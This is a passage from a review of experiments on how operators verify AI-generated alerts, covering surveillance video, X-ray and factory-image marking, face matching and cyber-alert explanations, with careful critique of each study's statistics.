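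Nourani and colleagues also measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. Agreement was highest with accurate explanations, lower when participants saw only the AI's answer, and lowest with inaccurate explanations. The researchers suggest that accurate explanations helped people recognise the AI's mistakes, but a high rate of agreement is not evidence of this. An example with three invented participants shows why.

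| | Correct AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers accepted | Mistakes | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 of 20 |
| Often misjudges the AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 of 20 |

The first and last agree with the AI equally often, but one is always right and the other is wrong 40% of the time. Mistakes and agreement have to be considered together:

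correct answers rejected = (mistakes − agreements + 16) ÷ 2

wrong answers accepted = (mistakes + agreements − 16) ÷ 2

People given accurate explanations made fewer mistakes than the answer-only group and agreed with the AI more often. Together, these results mean that they rejected fewer correct answers. The directions of the two changes are not enough to tell whether people also caught more of the AI's errors, because fewer mistakes would suggest that they did and more agreement would suggest that they didn't. This matters for alarms because an operator who dismisses a false alarm is catching an error.

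By the same reasoning, people with inaccurate explanations rejected more correct answers. Nourani and colleagues think poor explanations made participants distrust the AI and quickly answer the opposite. Participants may instead have clicked a bar, arrived at the wrong part of the video, not seen the event there, and concluded that it had not happened. Distrust should make people reject both correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, while looking in the wrong place should mainly affect "yes" answers. Nourani and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds of answer separately. An alarm is a kind of "yes", so either process could lead a control room operator to dismiss a real alarm.

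The inaccurate explanations in this experiment were unrelated to the question, as if an alert about the depot's north fence opened a clip of the car park. A vision-language model that mistakes a torch for a cutting tool makes a more plausible error. Because that error supports a false alarm, it might lead operators to accept false alarms rather than reject true ones. This experiment did not test that possibility.

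Participants were also poor judges of the explanations. They rated the accurate ones as more helpful, but the difference barely reached statistical significance, even though the inaccurate ones described something completely different. An operator's rating of an explanation may therefore be a weak guide to its quality.

After the main task, participants who had seen the AI's answers tried to predict how it would answer 20 new questions. Those who had also seen explanations did no better than those who had not, and the two groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the idea that faithful explanations teach people what kinds of mistakes a system makes. However, participants had seen only 20 examples, far fewer than an operator sees from the same detector over a year.

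### First impressions

Early experience of a system can matter more than its explanations. In *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), 114 students used similar software to check whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as not using pineapples on more than three days a week. They could search 30 videos, each labelled with a day, for an action, an object or a location. The software sorted the videos into matches and non-matches, and the students could open any of them to check.

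All the students worked on the same nine rules. About half started with rules that the software handled well, while the others started with rules for which it often returned false matches or missed important videos. Some students in each group could also see the relevant parts of each video, the most likely combinations, and the software's confidence in each part.

Students who saw the software's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes. The explanations had no significant effect on mistakes or time, and they did not reduce the effect of the order. Nourani and colleagues attribute this order effect to automation bias, meaning that students who had seen the software succeed kept relying on it when it failed. Tiredness is another possible cause, because these students also reached the harder rules later in a session of about an hour.

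The software was right more than 92% of the time on each of the things it detected well. The students who made fewer mistakes underestimated its accuracy on these things by more than the other students did, and they reported using the explanations less. Their distrust was partly mistaken, but it probably led them to check the videos more carefully. If the same is true of alarms, a manager who measures only whether operators' trust matches the system's accuracy could prefer the operators who make more mistakes.

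The explanations may have made little difference because all the students could already see part of an explanation. When the software found anything relevant in a video, it used the frame that best matched the search as the video's thumbnail. A student looking for a peeled onion could therefore see what had produced the match before opening the video. The experiment measures the effect of the extra details, but not the effect of showing students where the evidence is.

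If a new operator's first alerts happen to be accurate, the operator might be in the same position as the students who saw the software succeed first. Showing operators some convincing false alarms during training might help, but the experiment did not test training and used a system whose users started each search themselves.

### Charts beside the video

*Video Surveillance System Incorporating Expert Decision-making Process* (Hyodo, Saito and colleagues, 2023) describes a calving monitor that is closer to an alarm system, because it notifies a farmer when a cow seems about to give birth. Signs of calving include frequent changes between standing and lying, a raised tail, and more turning and walking. Three neural networks detect these signs from the cow's posture, rotation and movement over half an hour, and the system averages their results to get a probability of calving.

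Six people tested it, including four farmers and a professor and a student from an agricultural college. They judged 18 half-hour sequences, each with two displays. One display showed the video and the probability of calving. The other added the three separate probabilities, a chart of the cow's posture, comparisons of its rotation and movement with normal levels, and a map of its path seen from above.

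The charts contained information that participants could not easily get from the video in the time available. Watching all 36 half-hour videos in full would have taken 18 hours. The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes, including instructions, so participants had at most two and a half minutes per judgement on average.

Five of the six preferred the display with explanations. They tended to find the movement comparison more useful than the posture chart, which the four farmers generally considered unhelpful. The farmers could see whether a cow was standing or lying, but they had previously judged how much it moved by intuition. This fits the prediction that an explanation helps most when it adds something a person cannot readily see in the clip.

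The remaining participant, a farmer who had helped the researchers list the signs of calving, preferred the plain display because the charts often contradicted what he saw. Hyodo and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate details can interfere with judgement and make people distrust the system.

The display with charts also had less room for the video. The professor complained, "I don't want the video to be too small." At the depot, a chart could do more harm than good if it shrank the clip until the electrician's torch was no longer visible. A fair test would keep the video the same size in both conditions and leave the chart space empty in the control condition.

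Hyodo and colleagues knew which sequences came from the last three hours before calving and which came from a day earlier. They asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether they saw signs of calving. They could have used these ratings to calculate d′ for each display, but they report only preferences and comments, so the results do not show whether the charts helped anyone recognise a real alert. With only six participants, any estimate of d′ would have been very uncertain, and each person would have seen every sequence twice.

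### Rescue alerts with and without reasons

People's preferences did not match their performance in a 2023 Danish experiment on search-and-rescue alerts. Eight people completed it: five from the country's emergency management agency, one from a drone company, and two from a network of professional drone pilots. Their task was closer to alarm verification than the kitchen tasks were, because they had to decide quickly whether each alert justified sending someone to look.

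Five simulated drones searched an area for a missing person and placed alerts on a map. Each alert opened an aerial photograph with a red box around an object and a description of the missing person at the side. Participants could mark the object for inspection or ignore it. In half of the rounds, the alert also showed the type of object (human, clothing or trash), its colours, and the AI's confidence as a percentage. The alerts on the map were shaded according to that confidence.

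Each participant completed four rounds of two and a half minutes, at six or 14 alerts a minute, with and without the extra information. The box appeared on the picture in every round, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra information.

| | With extra information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 3.7 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Alerts needing inspection that participants ignored | About 44% | About 23% |
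| Perceived workload (out of 100) | 48.5 | 54.2 |
| Participants who preferred this version | 8 | 0 |

The percentages of ignored alerts are approximate because they are converted back from the transformed values that the researchers analysed. None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, though the difference in ignored alerts came close, with a p-value of 0.052 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

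The results do not show that the explanations caused people to miss more, because every round used different photographs. At the slower pace, the photographs with extra information had the lowest average resolution of all and those without it had the highest, so the photographs shown with explanations may have been harder to judge. The results also do not support treating the participants' unanimous preference as evidence that the explanations helped.

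The confidence figure may have been one source of harm. It measured how sure the AI was about the type of object, not how likely the object was to belong to the missing person. If the AI labelled a dark jacket "clothing" with 55% confidence, a participant might take this as a weak match and ignore it, even if the missing man was wearing a dark jacket. Participants rated the confidence figure the most useful part of the explanation, and some said they relied on it heavily. The "smoke bomb" display described earlier could be misread in the same way.

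Three brief explanatory items added no measurable time per alert, which is encouraging for very short explanations. But participants may not have read all of them, and most said that when they had only the picture and box, these were enough to answer confidently.

Participants were also reluctant to send anyone. Across all the rounds, excluding ambiguous objects, they marked 52% of the objects that needed inspection and 8% of those that did not. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means participants required strong evidence before acting. The instructions had emphasised that each inspection would take colleagues away from other work. Instructions may affect how many real alerts operators dismiss at least as much as explanations do.

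### Two events at once

A person who checks a single alert against the video may stop checking when several arrive together. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using a display for supervising several rescue drones. A map in the middle showed the drones' positions, and a panel on the right showed their video. When a drone changed its behaviour, a message on the map gave the reason, for example that it was flying lower and more slowly because it had detected mist.

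The researchers made five recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. They analysed written answers from 78 people recruited online, who each watched one recording, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Participants imagined they were emergency responders supervising the search, but could not control the display.

| Events in the recording | Online participants who checked the video |
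|---|---|
| One drone mistakes an object for a person | 81% looked or wanted to look |
| One drone correctly detects mist | 83% looked or wanted to look |
| Two drones report events, one of them wrongly | About 20% looked at the video from both |

With two events, most people looked at at least one drone's video. These figures come from what participants wrote afterwards, so they are less reliable than a record of where people looked. The figures for single events also include people who only wanted to check. Even so, the drop with just two alerts is large.

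Detailed explanations may have made the problem worse. In one recording with two events, the display gave only a short message for each, stating the event and the drone's response. In another, it added boxes with details of the flight changes and still pictures from the video. Among online participants, 64% of those shown the short messages understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those shown the detailed explanations. The groups averaged about 16 people, so the difference is two or three people.

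Six of the seven experienced participants noticed both drones' reports in the recording with short messages, and all seven confirmed from the video that one drone had found a person. But only two realised that the other drone's report was wrong. The short messages may therefore help operators follow the system's reports without helping them find its mistakes.

A few participants looked at the still pictures in the detailed explanation instead of the live video. This saves time if the pictures show what the operator needs, but the system chooses them, and if it has mistaken a fence post for a man, it might choose the frame in which the post looks most like a man. Annotated pictures may be less reliable than annotated video at getting operators to check the footage.

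Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations increased automation bias. Online participants answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly when a single drone mistook an object for a person, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the false report of a person.

However, every group received explanations, so the errors could have been just as common without them. The false report also involved an object that was hard to identify. Online participants made 15 complaints about recognising things in the video, and ten were about the recording for this report. Many people may have looked at the right evidence but been unable to interpret it. An enlarged clip might have helped them more than a different explanation.

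Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritizing explanations of uncertain decisions that could endanger the mission. Their display showed the detailed boxes only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. This rule would not help when the AI was confident but wrong, and they did not compare it with a rule that treated every alert the same way.

### Gathering alarms in one place

Nguyen and colleagues' Hotspot display reduces how far an operator's eyes have to move. It shows all the camera feeds in fixed positions and copies any feed with an alarm into an area near the middle of the screen. The copy stays there for two seconds after the alarm ends, gradually darkening, so that it doesn't flash on and off if the detector briefly loses the person. An operator can use the central area to dismiss false alarms and the original feeds to follow someone from camera to camera.

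Fourteen people from a university campus tested Hotspot against two other displays: one with no alarms, and one that put a red box around detected events in the ordinary feeds. Hotspot used the same boxes, so the comparison measures the effect of the layout, not of an explanation. Participants watched 16 animated scenes of road junctions for two minutes at a time and clicked on any scene with an important event. The important events were a person in a black suit and hat, someone dropping a bag, and someone walking on the grass.

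Hotspot helped most clearly in the scenario where the detector found all 18 important events and also raised 12 false alarms. Participants found 68% of the events with boxes alone and 86% with Hotspot, or about three more events. Hotspot did not differ significantly from boxes alone in the other three scenarios, which had more important events, a less sensitive detector, or both. Across all four scenarios, participants found 48% of the events with boxes alone and 56% with Hotspot.

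The 68% is surprisingly low, because participants could have found every event by clicking every red box. Each event lasted only five seconds, and participants reported missing some while looking at false alarms. They had more trouble reaching the evidence in time than interpreting it. A written reason beside each box could have made this worse by giving them more to read.

About 60% of the alarms in that scenario were real, which is far more than many operators can expect. Wrong clicks, on scenes without an important event, made up 8.6% of clicks with Hotspot and 10.5% with boxes alone, but this difference was not significant. Nguyen and colleagues had also excluded two people with wrong-click rates of about 21% because they judged that these people had not taken the task seriously. One had made most of their wrong clicks with Hotspot and the other with boxes alone. A wrong click is equivalent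 to confirming a false alarm, so excluding the people who made the most of them could hide a real problem with either display.

In a further test, eight people saw a copy of a feed in the central area and had to find the original. With no help, this took them 2.3 seconds on average. It took 1.0 second when each feed had a coloured number and the copy appeared as close as possible to the original. People were also faster with only the numbers or only the closer position than with no help. Times did not differ significantly between the three versions with help.

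A text alert could use the same idea by including the camera's coloured number, so that an operator who doubts the text can find the footage quickly. Colour alone may not be enough when several things happen at once. The rescue-drone display also matched each drone on the map to its video by colour, but some participants still lost track of which was which.

Gathering alarms in one place could also make operators neglect the rest of the screen. In the busiest scenario with the less sensitive detector, the software missed 24 of the 42 important events. Participants could find those 24 only by watching the ordinary feeds, which were smaller in Hotspot than in the other two displays. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people might pay less attention to the ordinary feeds over time, but two-minute sessions were too short to show whether this happens during a night shift.

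## Experiments with marked images: baggage screening, inspection and face matching

In many jobs, software marks a place in a still image and a person decides whether the mark is right. Airport staff check marked X-rays of bags, and factory inspectors check marked photographs of products. This is much like checking a box drawn on a video, and some of the experiments tested professional screeners, whose job is to verify security alarms.

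Still images differ from an operator's clip in ways that limit the comparison. They cannot show that a man stood at a fence for 40 seconds or that an upright shape never moved. Targets are also much more common in the experiments described below, where 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item and two-thirds of the factory products had a fault, whereas only one in fifty of an operator's alarms may be real. Participants usually also judged images that the software had passed as safe, which an operator who only verifies alerts never sees.

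### Marks on X-rays of bags

Some airports use software that searches X-rays of cabin bags for explosives. *Science & Security* (2019), the newsletter of the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a procedure called on-screen alarm resolution. The software highlights an area, and the screener decides whether it is harmless or might contain explosive material or a bomb.

Researchers have recommended alternatives to on-screen resolution. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared it with automated decision, in which the screener cannot overrule the software's alarm. They concluded that wide use of the software would increase the detection of explosives, but that airports should consider automated decision instead. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of decision support systems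 in relation to task difficulty*, recommend that every explosives alarm lead to a further search, for example by opening the bag.

This is probably because the image often doesn't show whether the alarm is correct. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) points out that people can easily mistake bare explosives for harmless organic material. Even when a box marks exactly the right place, the screener may see something that looks innocent and dismiss a correct alarm. Footage of a fence is usually better evidence, because most people can tell a man from a fox, though a blurred thermal image may not be. Sending a guard to the depot's fence also costs far more than opening a bag, so a site where most alarms are false could not simply copy the airport recommendation.

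The benefit of marking depends on how well screeners do without it. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) compared three explosives detectors in a study with airport screeners. A highly reliable detector helped screeners detect more explosives when they performed poorly without it. Screeners' compliance depended on how likely an alarm was to be real, which is consistent with the "cry wolf" effect described earlier.

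Müller and colleagues cite earlier baggage experiments in which marks helped most when screeners were inexperienced or when forbidden items were hard to tell from harmless ones. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared experts with novices who used an adjustable aid. Participants who found the aid more useful also trusted it more. Both measures are participants' opinions, so the link between them does not show that people trusted the aid the right amount.

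Marks can also draw attention away from other threats. Airport screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector had marked a different part of the bag. Müller and colleagues report the same effect, known as attentional tunnelling, from research on surgery and military surveillance.

The shape of the mark may affect how strong this effect is. In a medical experiment they cite, full circles around suspicious areas helped people find tumours there more than broken circles or pairs of bars did, but people who saw full circles were worse at finding tumours elsewhere in the image.

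### Alarms that state their confidence

A system can also tell the operator how sure it is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this with a simulated metro checkpoint. Participants had nine seconds to look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in each X-ray, with three kinds of help:

- A binary alarm labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe".
- A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags about which the system was less certain.
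- An automated decision hid the bags that the system considered safe, so participants checked only the others.

The system was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of the bags, and participants knew the figure in advance. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed results from 18, only six at each level of reliability. He explains one of the three exclusions, saying that the student had been less accurate than the system. Removing someone for that reason makes people look better in any comparison with the system.

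With the binary alarm, participants' sensitivity (d′) was higher than the system's at every level of reliability. It was about 1.8 against 1.05 for the least reliable system, and about 2.8 against 2.56 for the most reliable. With the likelihood alarm and the most reliable system, participants reached only 1.87, well below both the system's sensitivity and their own with the binary alarm.

The extra messages contained useful information. For the most reliable system, about 24 of 27 "Danger" messages were correct, compared with only three of seven "Warning" messages. Someone who obeyed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and tossed a coin for the other 16 bags in each hundred would have had a d′ of about 2.4. Participants did worse than that, so they must also have overruled some "Danger" or "Safe" messages. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, but the result comes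 from only six people and needs repeating.

Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems. The d′ results do not support this, because d′ did not differ significantly between the two formats at 70% or 80% reliability. The recommendation is based mainly on interviews and trust ratings, and nearly all the differences in those ratings were also not significant.

In every format, the system drew a red box around each item it detected, and all participants had its help. The experiment therefore tested the wording of the alarm, not the effect of the boxes.

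### Boxes in the right and wrong places

Müller and colleagues tested boxes that mark supposed faults in images, in two experiments, each with 30 people who were not professional inspectors. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a photograph of a chocolate mould holding 81 bars showed a small fault. Before each photograph, a message told them whether an AI had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty".

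The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its errors. It was right 70% of the time. The other 30% was split equally among missed faults, false alarms, and correct alarms with the box on the wrong bar. The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest faults to see. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer in that experiment.

| | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box |
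|---|---|---|
| Real fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Real fault, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Real fault that the AI missed (no box) | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Intact chocolate, no alarm (no box) | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The first experiment, which included easier faults, had the same pattern but smaller effects. Correct boxes reduced errors from 19% to 5%, and misplaced ones increased them from 17% to 27%.

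An operator sees only alerts, so the most relevant cases are the 100 photographs in each half that the AI called faulty. Of these, 85 had a real fault. The average error rates imply the following results for them:

| | Message only | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts confirmed | 68% | 89% |
| False alerts confirmed | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

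These figures are approximate because they come from group averages, but the gain in d′ is large. The boxes helped people tell real alerts from false ones, rather than just making them readier to say yes. Participants had five seconds to search 81 bars for a tiny crack, so the result fits the prediction that marking helps most when a target is hard to find.

Misplaced boxes did harm because people stopped searching too soon. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that they looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the actual fault in 54% of these photographs instead of 75%. Many apparently saw an intact bar inside the box and concluded that the whole alarm was false, the same mistake as in the earlier example of a misplaced box around a fence post.

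When the AI correctly reported a fault but misplaced the box, participants rejected the alarm because the explanation was wrong. They did so about as often as they overlooked faults that the AI had missed, so the misplaced box cancelled the benefit of the alarm. This was not overreliance in the usual sense, because someone who blindly accepted the AI's message would have been right in all of these cases.

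For every 100 real faults, correct boxes prevented about 31 errors and misplaced boxes caused about 25. At those rates, boxes would reduce missed faults overall if fewer than about 55% of them were misplaced. The true limit could be different, because people may change how they search if they often see misplaced boxes. An intruder might also learn to cause misplaced boxes, for example by leaving a decoy for the system to mark.

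False alarms caused less trouble. Boxes did not make participants accept more of them, and participants rejected them about a second faster (3.1 seconds instead of 4.1). If the same were true at the depot, boxes would save operators time on most of their alerts. But the depot's false alarms may be harder to recognise, because a warm fence post can look like a person, while an intact chocolate bar is easy to tell from a broken one. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which marks on false targets did lead people to accept them when the images were more confusing, such as terrain where trees resemble people.

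### When heatmaps help

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps, also called saliency maps, affect what people do. Forty-seven of them compared the maps with having no explanation:

| Result | Studies reporting it (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 |
| No effect | 33 |
| Harm | 14 |

The numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could report several results, such as a benefit for some images and harm for others. Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from them because they do not measure how large or consistent each effect was.

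How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They were most consistently useful for finding faults in the AI itself, such as having learned to recognise something from the background. An engineer could use them this way to discover that a detector at the depot reacts to darkness. Heatmaps rarely helped people judge what was in an image, which is what an operator does when verifying an alert. They did not improve the classification accuracy of experts looking for mines in sonar images, and they usually did not help doctors with medical images.

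Locating a feature is often not the hard part of such tasks. In one study, people estimated the age of a face, and a heatmap could show them the wrinkles but not how many years the wrinkles represented. In a study of chess players, however, one kind of heatmap did help them choose their moves. Müller suggests that heatmaps help when the main question is where something is. This could also explain why boxes were so useful for finding tiny faults in chocolate.

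In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. They could also make people agree with wrong answers, and in one study they led medical experts to see disease in normal images. An operator checking a false alarm could be misled in the same way. By contrast, heatmaps shown as feedback during training helped people learn to distinguish similar categories, such as bird species. A control room might therefore benefit more from using heatmaps in training on past alarms than on the live screen.

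The review also found that automated tests of a heatmap's quality, such as the blurring test described earlier, usually do not predict whether the heatmap helps people.

Müller excluded video and simulated explanations, so the review does not cover the chocolate experiments. Only 9% of the reviewed studies tested experts in the subject of the images, and just over half reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. The findings are therefore more useful for choosing which uses of heatmaps to test in control rooms than for estimating how large the effects would be there.

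### When the system is more accurate than the person

A person who checks the answers of a very accurate system may make the overall result worse. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, studied this with 160 people recruited online, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with help from a simulated face-recognition system. The system answered only "same" or "different", with no marks or reasons, and participants knew that it was right 95% of the time.

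Participants judged 82% of the pairs correctly on their own and 91% with the system's help. They would have reached 95% by accepting all of the system's answers. On average, they corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors but overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers.

People who trusted the system improved more overall, but they were also more likely to accept its mistakes. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, their average number of correct judgments fell from 1.55 without help to 1.06 when they saw the system's answers. Among people who did not trust it, the average fell from 1.57 to 1.33.

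Thirty-seven of the 160 people were more accurate than the system, which scored 95%, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Those who outperformed the system were also better than average at matching faces without help, so choosing operators who are good at face matching may matter as well as improving the display.

The comparison with the system alone is less worrying for most alarms. If only 2% of alerts are real, sending guards to every one would be unnecessary 98% of the time, and even a mediocre operator can improve on that. Operators are more likely to make the results worse if a second system has already removed most false alarms, because a dismissed alert is then more likely to be real.

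Carragher and colleagues did not test explanations, but their results suggest that an explanation would need to help people recognise the system's few mistakes without giving them new reasons to doubt its many correct answers.

### Looking back at the evidence

Medical research provides direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to look at an image again. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students, resident physicians and attending physicians to look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Each judged 24 X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct on 18 of them.

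Half of the participants could click a button to open an "evidence card". The card named a region of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. It gave no diagnosis, heatmap or confidence score. It was therefore closer to a text explanation with a location than to annotated video.

The table shows the results for the six X-rays on which the AI was wrong.

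| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between the AI's advice and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Both were larger when the AI was wrong, so the card was associated with the most extra checking when checking was most needed. But frequent eye movements can also be a sign of confusion, and people may look at an X-ray longer without understanding it.

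The difference in the last row is nine more correct rejections out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that the card improved diagnosis. With the card available, participants returned to the image more often, but many still failed to recognise the mistake, and they accepted more than 40% of the wrong advice.

These results support the prediction that text will lead people back to the evidence if it specifies where to look. For the electrician at the depot, a similar card might read, "Check the object in the man's right hand at 02:00:20." The operator could then see that it was a torch, if the footage was clear enough. Participants with the card looked at the X-ray for 0.9 seconds longer than the others, but for about the same share of their time, so they probably took longer to decide overall. An operator with a queue of alarms would need that extra time for each alert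 on which they used the card.

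## Experiments comparing text and graphics for cyber alerts

Security software also raises alarms about computers, for example when a machine starts sending files to an unknown address. The analyst who checks such an alarm works from logs, network addresses and telemetry (the stream of measurements a machine sends about itself) instead of video. An operator at the depot can see from the clip that the "cutting tool" is a torch, but an analyst may need several minutes with a log to discover that an explanation is wrong. Explanations could therefore help more with cyber alerts than with video, but their mistakes are harder to catch.

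The cyber alert experiments are still useful for surveillance because some of them compare written explanations with graphical ones, which none of the video experiments described earlier did directly.

### Which format analysts prefer

In *Improved Detection and Response via Optimized Alerts*, McRee (2022) surveyed security analysts and managers about three scenarios, each with results shown as text and as a graphic. Respondents chose the format they preferred and rated 18 statements about its usefulness and ease of use, their attitude to it and their intention to use it. Of the 81 people who finished, 59 chose the graphic every time and 22 chose text at least once. On a scale from 18 to 126, the people who always chose graphics gave ratings about 8 points higher on average, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046).

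McRee's participants sorted themselves into two groups by preference, and people who like charts may simply give higher ratings, so the comparison does not show that graphics are more usable. Participants did not have to decide whether an alert was real, so the survey also cannot support McRee's conclusion that organisations can fight threats more effectively by emphasising visual alerts. In a published peer review of *Improved Detection and Response via Optimized Alerts*, the reviewer asked for a better description of the scenarios because the results were hard to understand without it.

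*Command line or pretty lines?* (2007) reports an experiment in which the text interface consisted of typed commands rather than explanations. The commands gave people better control over the details of their analysis than a visual interface did, but a sentence attached to an alarm doesn't offer that control.

### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions as well as opinions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in computer security classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation:

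- A confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the AI thought a threat was.
- A written reason of two or three sentences gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion.
- A counterfactual stated what would have changed the result, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Some alerts also had sliders for trying out other values.
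- A hybrid showed the confidence bar first and the written reason on request.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Workload (out of 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (out of 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First judgement changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

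The closest comparison of text with graphics is between the written reason and the confidence display. The six-point gap in accuracy is about six of the 96 judgements made with each style, and Rajhans does not list it among the significant differences. The hybrid was significantly more accurate than either the reason or the display alone, which suggests that whether text or graphics are better may be the wrong question. The bar shows the analyst how sure the system is, and the text gives a reason that the analyst can compare with the data.

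The counterfactual was about as accurate as the hybrid but took the most time and effort. For the electrician at the depot, it might read, "If the man had kept walking, the system would not have raised this alert." An operator could learn a lot from that sentence, but only if it correctly described how the detector behaves.

Every participant had an explanation for every alert, so the experiment cannot show whether any style of explanation was better than no explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did compare performance with and without explanations. SHAP estimates how much each piece of input data raised or lowered a model's score. People did not perform significantly better when they checked alerts with SHAP explanations than without them, and the model's confidence score remained their main source of evidence.

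Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. To show that their trust was well calibrated, Rajhans would have to compare it with the AI's accuracy, which the paper does not give.

Participants read the written reasons quickly, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, but does not say how often. The speed may therefore reflect less checking. The resulting design guidelines still recommend written reasons as the main explanation for trainees, with the counterfactual as a second step.

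### Measuring appropriate reliance

Finding out whether an explanation causes overreliance requires knowing what people would have decided without the AI. Researchers often ask for a first answer, then show the AI's advice and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures for this procedure, which count only the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

appropriate AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

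appropriate self-reliance = correct first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Appropriate AI reliance and appropriate self-reliance would ideally both be 1. Suppose an operator's first answer is wrong on five alerts that the AI judges correctly, and the operator changes four of them. Appropriate AI reliance is 4/5, or 0.8. If the operator's first answer is right on three alerts that the AI gets wrong, but the operator keeps only one of those answers, appropriate self-reliance is 1/3, or 0.33. This operator mostly follows the AI's advice, whether or not it is right.

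*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agree from the start. Measures of reliance therefore discard many decisions, and a person's score may depend on only one or two cases. They are also hard to apply to alarms, because an operator normally learns of the alert before seeing the clip. To get an operator's initial judgment, researchers would have to show the clip without saying that it had triggered an alarm.

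### A conversation instead of a dashboard

Nguyen (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used these measures to study alerts about attacks on drone networks. Fifty-seven participants, who needed experience with AI but not with security, reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The AI was right on 14 of them. One group received no explanation, another had a dashboard with charts, telemetry and network traffic logs, and a third could question a language model, which answered in prose.

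| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Accepting all the AI's answers would have given an accuracy of 0.70. People without explanations scored lower than this, those with the conversation scored about the same, and those with the dashboard scored less than 5 percentage points higher. On these figures, when the AI contradicted a correct first answer, people using the conversation kept their answer only about one time in nine. Nguyen suggests that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data, whereas seeing the raw data on the dashboard may have encouraged people to check it.

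The published statistics do not fit a study of 57 people, however. Nguyen compares the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, whose result, H, grows with both the number of observations and the difference between groups. As an approximation,

H = (number of observations − 1) × share of the variation that lies between groups

With three equal groups and the published averages and spreads, about 19% of the variation in self-reliance lies between groups. H should then be about 56 × 0.19, or between 10 and 11, but the published value is 38.26. The H for agreement, 33.66, is also several times larger than expected. Nguyen's unit of analysis is unclear. An H of 10 would still be significant, so this discrepancy alone would not overturn the conclusion about self-reliance.

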